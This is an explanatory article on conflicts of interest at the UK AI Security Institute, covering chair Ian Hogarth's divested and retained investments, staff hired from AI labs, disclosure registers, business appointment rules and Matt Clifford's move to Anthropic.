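# Conflicts of interest in staffing the UK AI Safety Institute

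## What is the Institute, and why does it matter who works there?

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. These models come from a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier AI companies or labs. Much of the expertise needed to test the models is in those firms, and the Institute has hired from them. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, held stakes in several AI companies when the government appointed him in June 2023. Both the hiring and his investments raise the possibility of a conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could affect how someone does a public job, or could reasonably appear to.

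### Four names, two ministries

The government announced the body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. By September 2023 ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. AI labs were close to the project from early on. Viscount Camrose (2023) reported that September, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce "deep access" to their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the Institute to a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of the same three companies, who told him that the pace of development had surprised even them.

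Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, published its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper made the Taskforce's researchers the core of a permanent institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed with DSIT's policy teams, so the people testing models were no longer also responsible for spreading the technology.

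The Institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that "Security" better described work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

In July 2026 the Institute also changed ministries. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as Prime Minister, according to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*. The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, places the Institute in the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. The AI Security Institute's home page was out of date in October and still listed it under DSIT. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to run the government's AI strategy.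 This new body is unrelated to the taskforce that Hogarth chaired in 2023.

### Work, size and leadership

DSIT gave the Institute three functions at its founding: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation systematically assesses what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model would help an attacker acquire a weapon, whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, or whether it can deceive the people supervising it.

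In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) said the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. The whole workforce is larger, having grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a notice about a departing strategist. The AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year in mid-2026. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 included £240 million for the Institute, an average of £60 million a year.

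Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026 and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the work of setting up the Institute as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a post he held until July 2024, according to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Henry de Zoete*. He took over from an interim director, Adam Beaumont of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Beaumont had replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports.

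Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair. The Cabinet Office announced the move in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In June 2026, the Institute's page listed Hogarth as chair and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. The last two directors came from government. Leung and Irving had both worked at AI labs, and the Institute has drawn on company experience mainly for technical roles.

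### Influence without legal powers

The Institute is not a regulator, as DSIT made explicit in 2023. DSIT added that the Institute would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Institute also cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access depends on the labs' goodwill. That access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026.

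When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not promise them and replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions.

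A lab could gain from having a friend at the Institute because the Institute's tests affect companies, most directly through the flaws they uncover. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities before release because the Institute had found them. Narayan's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no count or examples. Fixing a flaw takes engineers' time and may delay a launch. If testers miss a flaw or play it down, the product is released with it. The stakes rise as models become more capable. According to the Lords transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

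The Institute also has influence with ministers. In a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said its role is to build up evidence on AI risks that informs government decisions. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's personal adviser on AI. In November, the Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the Prime Minister in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

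Future law may matter even more to the companies. In March 2025, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025) restated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given in October, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave the Institute a significant role in shaping technical standards. If Parliament passes such a law, its drafters will probably start from the tests and thresholds the Institute has already worked out. Labs would then have to comply for years with judgements that a few dozen researchers made when nothing was binding.

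Evaluations leave room for bias because they have no pass mark. Testers decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push a model and how to word their findings. Someone with a reason to go easy on a company could do so in any of these decisions, and an outsider would struggle to notice. Testers also see commercial secrets. The Institute advertises "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches and unreleased models. This knowledge would be valuable to an investor or a rival employer, so a conflict of interest could harm a company as well as favour one.

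### Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

DSIT's annual report describes conflicts of interest as personal or business interests that may conflict, or may be perceived to conflict, with someone's responsibilities. People commonly distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts.

- **Actual:** the tester owns shares in a lab and is writing the report on that lab's new model.
- **Potential:** the tester owns the same shares but works on something unrelated to the lab. A change of assignment would make the conflict actual.
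- **Perceived:** the tester sold every share before starting work, but the public has only ever heard about the investment. No private interest remains, and people still have reason to doubt the report.

Perceived conflicts of interest can damage the Institute's influence as well as its public image. It cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so they have influence only as far as companies, ministers and the public believe them.

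Officials call any step that deals with a conflict "mitigation", and the right step depends on where the conflict comes from. Shares are the simplest case. Their value depends on how well the company does, and the owner can end the conflict by divestment, which means giving them up, usually by selling them. Selling shares in a private company can be slow because they aren't traded on a stock exchange, where buyers are easier to find.

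Past employment, unlike a financial stake, cannot be sold. A former employee may still have friends at the old firm, believe in its way of doing things, or take pride in the safeguards now being tested. Technology companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a former employee often has a financial stake as well. DSIT has treated past jobs as worth declaring, and the tables of directors' interests in its annual report even include one director's earlier internship at a consulting firm. The usual mitigation is recusal, or standing aside from a particular decision. That works well for a board member who faces a conflict twice a year, but for a senior scientist from one of the three or four labs that matter most, full recusal could rule out a large part of the job.

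The hope of a future job is even harder to police, because there may be nothing to declare until an offer arrives. A tester who expects to apply for a job at a lab has a reason not to annoy it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the Institute pays less than the private sector, which must tempt at least some of its staff to move to industry.

Conflicts of interest concern individuals, but the larger worry is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith, since officials can drift towards an industry's views when they depend on it for information, colleagues and later careers.

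The Institute faces the same pressures that lead to regulatory capture, though strictly speaking the term does not apply because the Institute does not regulate. In one respect the pressures are stronger, because the Institute has to ask for documents that a regulator could demand from a hostile company. Even staff with no private interests therefore have a reason to keep the labs content, and rules on shareholdings do not remove it.

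### Recruitment outside open competition

Most British civil servants are hired through fair and open competition, which an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces. The Institute found this process too slow. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Institute approached the regulator in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were among the most sought-after in their field and were used to starting work about a week after applying.

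Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission then piloted Class Approvals, each of which lets the Institute hire a small number of people into a defined type of role if it follows agreed steps, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors how the Institute uses the permission, and was satisfied enough to expand the pilot, raise DSIT's allowance of exceptions and offer the method to other organisations.

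The safeguards the Commission describes cover merit and process, but not a candidate's shares or former employer. The Commission's job is to protect fair recruitment, while the hiring ministry is responsible for conflicts of interest. The Commission's approval is therefore not a check on conflicts.

The Commission publishes a monthly list of exceptions with names, job titles and lengths of appointment, but only from Pay Band 2 upwards, roughly the rank of a director in a ministry, so researchers below that grade do not appear. The list also covers secondments, in which an outside employer lends someone to government. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) explains that these count as exceptions even after an open competition. In 2023, DSIT thanked companies for their interest in seconding people to the Institute. A secondee from a lab would have conflicts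 of interest from both past and future employment with the same firm.

### The rules that apply

Different rules cover the staff and the chair. Staff came under DSIT's conflicts policy, which deals with interests held while in the job. Under the business appointment rules, staff who leave may need permission for a new post, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period. The chair, an outside appointee, comes under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. Under the Code, board members should declare private interests that could conflict with their duties and stay out of decisions in which they have a financial interest.

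The reorganisation of July 2026 abolished DSIT, whose policy on conflicts of interest had covered the Institute. The Cabinet Office took over the Institute and presumably the duty to manage these conflicts, but the government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention them.

Outsiders can see only part of how the rules work. DSIT's annual report lists the significant interests of the ministry's executive and non-executive directors, who do not include Hogarth, Leung or Irving. Parliament can ask questions, with mixed results. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a Commons committee, complained to de Zoete that the Institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

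Much therefore depends on one official, the Permanent Secretary, who is the most senior civil servant in a ministry and approves the mitigations for an appointee's conflicts of interest. At DSIT in June 2023 that was Sarah Munby, so she had to deal with the investments of the Taskforce's new chair.

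## What did Ian Hogarth own, and how was the conflict handled?

On 18 June 2023 the government announced Hogarth's appointment as chair of the Taskforce, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. He had founded the live-music start-up Songkick and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In 2021 he had set up Plural, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young private companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable.

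Officials addressed Hogarth's conflicts of interest in the notes for editors to the UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He had agreed to several mitigations, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Officials were putting the mitigations in place "with effect from the start of his role" and promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work changed. They named no companies and set no date for completing the mitigations. One of the holdings was in Anthropic, one of the labs that promised the Taskforce access to their models.

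### Questions from the Lords

On 12 September 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held the first public hearing of its inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hogarth was one of four witnesses. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how he was managing his conflicts, and asked in particular about "the business that is still investing" in new technologies.

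Hogarth replied that he and Munby had gone through every investment he had made, worked out which fell within the Taskforce's scope, and agreed mitigations such as divestments. He called this "reasonably expensive" and saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job he did on top of his day job. His answer, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), covered his own investments but not Plural's, although Stowell had asked about the business.

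Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, as much for Hogarth's protection as anybody else's. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but gave the companies' commercial position as a reason to wait "until it is all done". So at least some of the work was unfinished three months into the job.

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, also gave evidence that afternoon. Hogarth held shares in the company. Brooks welcomed Hogarth's appointment and urged the government to invest in openly released models, which Stability AI made. Nobody mentioned the shareholding when Stowell asked about conflicts, so anyone who did not already know about it could not take it into account. Brooks's remarks are not evidence of favouritism, and he was partly arguing against the government's focus on the most advanced models.

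Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September, according to the list of letters in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and signed a joint statement of the measures, which she would not publish because it was commercially sensitive. She explained in general terms that the mitigation for each holding depended on the type of business and the type of holding. DSIT's ordinary conflicts policy applied to Hogarth, and the business appointment rules would apply when his term ended. Munby wrote that they "are putting in place" the mitigations, so the work was still under way after four months.

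Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A buyer who knows that an owner has to sell can offer less, and a private company may not want outsiders to know the price of its shares. But neither concern was a reason to keep secret the promises to stay out of procurement decisions and to keep official information confidential. DSIT later published both promises without giving any share prices, and could have done so in 2023.

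Munby offered to discuss the details in person, and the committee met her in private. Stowell wrote to her again on 30 November. The committee later cited that letter when it argued that more openness at the start would help appointees confidently answer questions about their finances.

### The committee's findings and the government's reply

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the Communications and Digital Committee noted that Hogarth and his "investment platform" had invested extensively in businesses connected with the policy he was to lead. The committee commended his public service, acknowledged his financial loss, and was reassured that the government took the issue seriously.

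The committee saw "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. It also believed that policy had moved during 2023 from balancing innovation with risk towards a primary focus on AI safety, a change from which an investor in Anthropic and in makers of safety tools might have profited. The committee's finding deserves some weight because members had questioned both Hogarth and Munby. But the committee did not report examining the sales themselves, and the public cannot read what Munby told it in private.

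The committee criticised the government for setting no deadline for confirming publicly that the mitigations were complete, and for releasing too little information about the kinds of mitigation it was using. It recommended that in future the government make a public statement within six months of appointing someone to a high-profile AI post, and provide more "high-level information" about their mitigations. For Hogarth, six months would have ended in December 2023. The committee did not ask for a full list of his investments.

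Michelle Donelan (2024), then Technology Secretary, sent the government's reply in April. She wrote that everyone joining the Institute's Research Unit had to declare conflicts, and that the Permanent Secretary had agreed the process for mitigating them. She did not take up the proposed six-month statement, and the rule she described was for researchers, whereas the committee's example had been the chair.

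Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May that she was disappointed. She wanted safeguards against regulatory capture to "go beyond declaring interests", and warned that even an unfounded perception of closeness between technology leaders and policymakers could do lasting damage to public trust. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* quotes a DSIT spokesperson's response to her letter. The quoted remarks cover copyright, competition and research funding, but not conflicts of interest.

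### What Hogarth sold and what he kept

DSIT first published the official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, on 18 October 2024, exactly 16 months after the appointment notice and ten months after the committee's six-month standard would have required a statement. DSIT had launched its collection of such registers, *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), only four days earlier, so Hogarth may not have been the only appointee whose interests took a long time to be published. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, in the last letter Parliament lists for the inquiry.

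DSIT updated the register on 24 February 2025. The updated version names five companies in which Hogarth had invested.

| Company | Business | Within the Institute's scope, according to DSIT? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Builds the Claude models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | AI safety start-up | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Makes security tools for AI applications | Yes | Sold his shares |
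| Stability AI | Builds the image generator Stable Diffusion | Yes | Kept his shares but gave up any personal financial gain |
| Faculty | Develops AI systems for businesses and government | No | Sold his shares anyway |

DSIT does not give the size or value of any holding, so an outsider cannot work out how much Hogarth gave up. It also gives no sale dates. Hogarth's evidence and Munby's letter show only that the process as a whole was unfinished in autumn 2023. The sales were complete by February 2025 at the latest, and probably by October 2024, because DSIT said the February update reflected his reappointment and mentioned no other change.

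No official itemised list of Hogarth's investments appears to have been public before October 2024. The Lords committee cited his website and the business database Crunchbase as evidence of them. The public could therefore find some of the companies, but not what he and DSIT had agreed to do about each one.

Stability AI is the least clear case. Hogarth "has made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from his shares, but DSIT does not describe the arrangements or explain why he did not sell. He might have promised any proceeds to charity. If the arrangements are sound, he has no financial reason to favour the company. He may still care how the company does because he backed it, but the same is true of the companies whose shares he sold.

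DSIT's test did not require Hogarth to sell his stake in Faculty. DSIT does not explain this sale either, but Faculty works for government clients, so avoiding the appearance of a conflict would have been a sensible reason to sell.

### How the price rule worked

Hogarth became chair in June 2023 and sold his shares at their price from that month, whatever they were worth when the sale went through. DSIT's stated aim was to stop him benefiting financially from anything that happened after his appointment. The fixed price also helps explain how officials could describe a mitigation in the June 2023 press release as taking effect from the start of the role, even if the sale came months later.

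In a hypothetical case, a new chair owns 10,000 shares in a private AI company, each worth £50 on the day of appointment, for a total of £500,000. The sale takes nine months, and by then a large investor has bought into the company and each share is worth £80. The stake would now sell for £800,000 at the market price, but under the rule the chair receives £500,000, so the buyer gets shares worth £300,000 more than they paid.

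If the price instead falls to £30, the result depends on whether a buyer committed to the June price in advance, which DSIT does not say. A buyer who did still has to pay £500,000. Otherwise, nobody is likely to pay more than the £300,000 the shares are now worth.

| Invented share price at sale | Market value of the stake | Chair receives if the buyer committed to the June price | Chair receives if there was no commitment |
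|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £800,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| £50 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| £30 | £300,000 | £500,000 | £300,000 |

The rule removes the incentive to delay a sale in the hope of a better price. It also prevents the chair from profiting by using the post to push the price above its June level. This was a real concern with Anthropic, because Amazon announced in September 2023, while Hogarth's mitigations were still incomplete, that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. If he still held his shares then, any increase in their value from the deal went to someone else.

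The chair may still have other incentives. Unless a buyer has committed in advance, the chair loses money if the price falls before the sale, and so has a reason to protect the company from bad news. A chair might also want the buyer, who gains £300,000 in the example, to be a friend or business partner. DSIT does not identify the buyers of Hogarth's shares or explain how the June 2023 prices were set. Shares in private companies are harder to value because they have no daily market price. There is no evidence that Hogarth took advantage of either omission, and DSIT could fix both by adding a few lines to the register.

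### Recusal, confidentiality and Plural

Hogarth also promised to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his role as chair with his outside interests.

The procurement promise is narrow, because most of the Institute's power over AI companies lies in choosing what to test and how to report the results. That limit matters little for Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera once the shares are sold, but for Stability AI the protection depends on the undisclosed arrangements. However, DSIT calls its list the "principal requirements" of the agreement, so Hogarth may have accepted other, undisclosed recusals.

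Confidentiality is difficult to enforce because Hogarth has roles at both the institute and Plural, where he is a general partner. General partners normally choose investments and take a share of the profits. He can keep a lab's plans from his colleagues at Plural and still have them in mind when he considers a start-up that will compete with the lab or depend on it. DSIT's promise, as worded, covers sharing information with outside interests but does not mention using it.

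Under DSIT's recusal arrangement for Plural, Hogarth continues his normal work there but takes no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. He also agreed to have no direct economic interest in such companies, except as a "minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle". A collective investment vehicle pools money from many people and has a manager who decides what to buy. Hogarth could therefore keep a small share of someone else's fund if its manager bought shares in a lab.

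The exception is reasonable in principle, since a passive investor does not choose the fund's investments and may not know about them. But DSIT sets no limit on the amount of money, and a small share of a large fund can be worth a lot. The agreement also lets Plural invest in companies within the Institute's scope, provided that Hogarth's partners make the decision. DSIT does not list Plural's investments or disclose whether he has ever had to recuse himself.

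The business appointment rules may not help much here, because Hogarth has worked at Plural throughout his time as chair and so would not be taking up a new post there.

City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reports that Plural moved its headquarters from London to Estonia in a restructuring in February, apparently of 2025. Hogarth had controlled 20% of the British company, Plural UK Management, which a new Estonian company now wholly owns. His promises bind him wherever the firm is based, so the move does not create a new conflict. But it makes the register harder to use, because DSIT lists the British company among his directorships and does not mention the Estonian parent or any stake he may have in it.

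### Companies outside the scope

Hogarth also has financial interests in companies that DSIT judged to be unrelated to the Institute's work. DSIT does not name these companies or say how many there are. Hogarth declared the interests to the Permanent Secretary, who required no mitigation. His wife runs Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up, and DSIT judged her investments to be unrelated to the Institute's work too.

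Hogarth's directorships show some of his other business interests. He chairs Phasecraft, which writes software for quantum computers, and is a director of Proxima Fusion, which is designing fusion power plants. Both companies do work far removed from testing AI models. Two others do work closer to it. Oriole Networks develops equipment that uses light to connect chips in AI data centres, and Unitary has built AI tools for moderating online content. City AM reports that Plural holds shares in an AI firm called Robin.

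None of these three is a frontier AI company, so the Institute would not normally test their models. Their connection with its work is indirect. Oriole, for example, would benefit if labs built more data centres, and government AI policy could affect how many they build. That is a much weaker conflict than owning part of Anthropic, and DSIT may well have been right to require nothing. But outsiders have to accept that judgement without seeing the full list or the reasoning.

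The boundary can also move as the Institute's work changes. In February 2025 the government renamed the Institute and presented fraud and child sexual abuse as part of its work. Content moderation is closer to those subjects than to biological weapons. DSIT had promised to check regularly for such changes. It updated the register ten days after the renaming but recorded no new review of which companies were in scope.

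### Did he stay on as chair?

DSIT lists three consecutive terms for Hogarth, the last due to end on 9 December 2025. It describes posts like his, which ministers fill directly, as usually short-term. Yet the AI Security Institute still named him as chair in June 2026, and the register records no fourth term.

The government probably extended Hogarth's appointment without updating the register. The Institute may instead have left an old name on its website, but that is less likely because the same page correctly showed Adam Beaumont as interim director. If the government did extend the appointment, the most recent official account of Hogarth's interests dates from February 2025, and the ministry whose Permanent Secretary agreed his mitigations no longer exists.

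## Who came from AI companies, and what rules cover their interests?

Hogarth's conflicts came mainly from shares, and DSIT eventually published a list of them. The public usually knows little about the researchers and advisers who came from AI companies beyond their former employers.

### Leung, Irving and Christiano

Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she moved to the Institute, which tests OpenAI's models, and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, also made her his adviser on AI, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She held both roles for about a year, splitting her time between Downing Street and the Institute. That is a lot of influence for one person, but there is no public evidence that she used it to help OpenAI.

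Leung gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office. She became vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office did not say how officials would handle any conflict between the fellowship and her government roles.

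Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. The Institute tests DeepMind's models and has expanded its research collaboration with the company under a new memorandum of understanding. There is an obvious case for former DeepMind staff to recuse themselves from decisions about such an agreement, although the Institute would have good reasons to work with DeepMind whoever its chief scientist was.

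Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, was an early outside adviser to the Taskforce. Advisers have less control than staff over how testers examine a model or word their findings, but they can influence which risks the organisation takes seriously.

Neither Irving nor Leung appears to have faced published criticism by name over a conflict of interest, and there is no public evidence that either holds shares in an AI company. The government also does not appear to have published figures on how many of the Institute's staff came from AI companies or left to join them, and three well-known people are a poor guide to a technical staff of more than 100.

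### The Citizens investigation

In October 2023 The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, warned in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* that private interests could unduly influence the Taskforce. It also said that several members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the movement's donors have funded much of the research on that risk.

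| Person | Role in 2023 | Main links reported by The Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in it in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Founded Mila, an academic AI centre in Montreal that received $10 million from Google through three grants, the first in 2016 |
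| David Krueger | Researcher | Received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies and helped Mila get $2.4 million from one funder, Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million |

These are specific claims about money and jobs that other people can check. The Citizens had much less support for its suggestion that the Taskforce might sideline public safety in favour of a "neoliberal digital future", and it did not identify a decision that any of these links had changed. Some of the article was guilt by association. The Citizens noted, for example, that Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that had received $5 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This connection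 has no obvious bearing on how Christiano would judge an AI model.

The links in the table could also affect someone's judgement in different ways. Google gave money to Mila, not to Bengio personally, but the head of a research centre has a reason to stay on good terms with a donor. Clifford's link ran the opposite way from Hogarth's, since DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's firm. Krueger's funding is better evidence of his beliefs than of loyalty to a company, and a funder worried about AI might well want him to be tougher on the labs. But Open Philanthropy had also given money to OpenAI, so the movement and the companies were not fully separate.

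The Citizens asked DSIT the most important question, whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and got no answer. If he did, he stood to gain from the success of a company whose models the Taskforce was preparing to test. DSIT's silence is not evidence that he had a stake, but a one-line reply could have settled the matter. DSIT also did not explain what its conflicts policy, which the Taskforce had promised to apply to all appointments, meant in practice.

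### What a declaration tells the public

In 2024 the government told the Lords committee that everyone joining the Institute's Research Unit had to declare conflicts, which answered part of what The Citizens had asked. Staff make these declarations to their employer, and the public does not know how many declared a stake in a lab, how large the stakes were or what DSIT required. The government's statement also did not set out a general rule, such as a ban on testing a former employer's models or on keeping its shares.

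A freedom of information request can prompt the government to publish an appointee's interests. On 12 September 2024 someone asked DSIT for the declarations of Clifford and Saul Klein, two shareholders in the AI company Faculty who held government roles. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the ministry published Clifford's register of interests on 10 October, the day it replied, because he was an appointee of the Secretary of State and there was wider public interest in his declaration. Klein's interests were already in the annual report. Hogarth's register was published eight days after Clifford's. The request may have contributed to that too, though DSIT has not given it as the reason.

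DSIT withheld the value of individual shareholdings as personal data, along with the names of officials below the senior civil service. It would probably withhold details of a named researcher's shares for the same reason. DSIT also had no total for the conflicts it identified when Clifford led a review of AI policy that summer, and it may not have counted how many Institute staff had declared shares in AI companies either.

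Parliamentary questions are another route, and MPs have used them to ask about senior appointees. In May 2026 one MP asked about possible conflicts in the appointment of Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist, to run a government investment fund for AI. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) pointed to a three-month competitive selection process. The fund is separate from the Institute, and a question about one named appointee would not reveal what ordinary researchers own.

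### What Clifford declared

In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, in June 2024, and that his public register did not include the role. The newsletter said it understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that DSIT had left it out. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and advised no AI company. Hakluyt Capital said he had stepped down the week the newsletter began asking questions.

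The register also omitted investments held through Entrepreneur First. The newsletter Democracy for Sale understood that DSIT considered the details commercially sensitive, the same reason Munby had given for not publishing her agreement with Hogarth. If the newsletter is right, Clifford had followed the rules on declaring interests, but the public still could not see all of them.

The February 2025 version of DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct investments, none of them in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One is in Phasecraft, the quantum software company that Hogarth chairs, and Clifford had also invested in Plural Platform, a fund apparently run by Hogarth's firm. These links mean that the Institute's chair and the vice-chair of its advisory board had business interests in common, which could make it awkward for one to challenge the other. They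 do not give either man a reason to favour an AI lab.

DSIT's conditions for Clifford were in some ways stricter than Hogarth's. They applied to his job as the Prime Minister's AI opportunities adviser, which he began in January 2025, and covered companies that use AI or supply computing power as well as those that train models. He could not make new investments in this area or take part in any public procurement decisions. For ten weeks after leaving, he could not take part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions. He also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty within six months, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, and had sold them all by February 2025.

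The register contains no separate conditions for his role at the Institute. DSIT told him only that it did not expect that role to conflict with the adviser's job.

### When staff leave

The business appointment rules apply to civil servants at every level for one or two years after they leave, depending on seniority. When a new job needs approval, the person must get a final decision before signing a contract, announcing the job or starting it.

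Two dangers the rules are meant to prevent would matter a great deal at the Institute. One is the suspicion that a job is a reward for past favours, such as a lenient assessment of a model. The other is that a new employer might gain an unfair advantage from what its recruit knows about competitors.

Until 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on moves by ministers and the most senior officials. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) covers one of its last cases, an application from Lord Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, to work for Anthropic. The government then abolished the committee. The Civil Service Commission, which also oversees the Institute's special recruitment route, now advises on moves by the most senior officials. Its *Advisory Board Member, UKAI* (2026) covers a former Government Chief Digital Officer who joined the advisory board of a trade organisation.

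Ministries decide on less senior staff themselves. DSIT (2026) published four such decisions for January to March 2026, including one on the head of AI incubation, who joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. None of the four job titles included the AI Security Institute. All four started their new jobs 5 to 18 days after leaving the civil service. DSIT told them not to use privileged information. It also banned three of them from lobbying the government for their new employers for one year, and the fourth for two years.

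A lobbying ban would barely restrain a researcher who left the Institute to build models at a lab. The ban on using privileged information is more relevant but hard to enforce, because a former tester cannot forget how a rival's safeguards work and the new employer may never know where an idea came from. A waiting period would help more, since knowledge of an unreleased model loses much of its value once the model is out, but it would also make the Institute a less attractive place to work.

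The published decisions do not show whether the Institute's researchers face stricter terms. DSIT limited its lists to the two lower grades of the senior civil service, roughly deputy directors and directors, and to special advisers at the same level. The lists would not include a researcher below those grades who moved to OpenAI, with or without conditions.

### Clifford's move to Anthropic

The best-documented recent case of a British appointee joining a lab is Clifford's, which happened outside the Institute. He had been the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. ARIA is a separate public body that funds high-risk scientific research, including work on AI. It has no part in the Institute's testing, so the case is evidence of how the government handles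 a conflict of interest with a lab, but not of any problem with the tests.

On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic full-time and would stay on as ARIA's chair. As Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, he would deal with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying that Clifford would stand aside from any matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made procurement and programme-level spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

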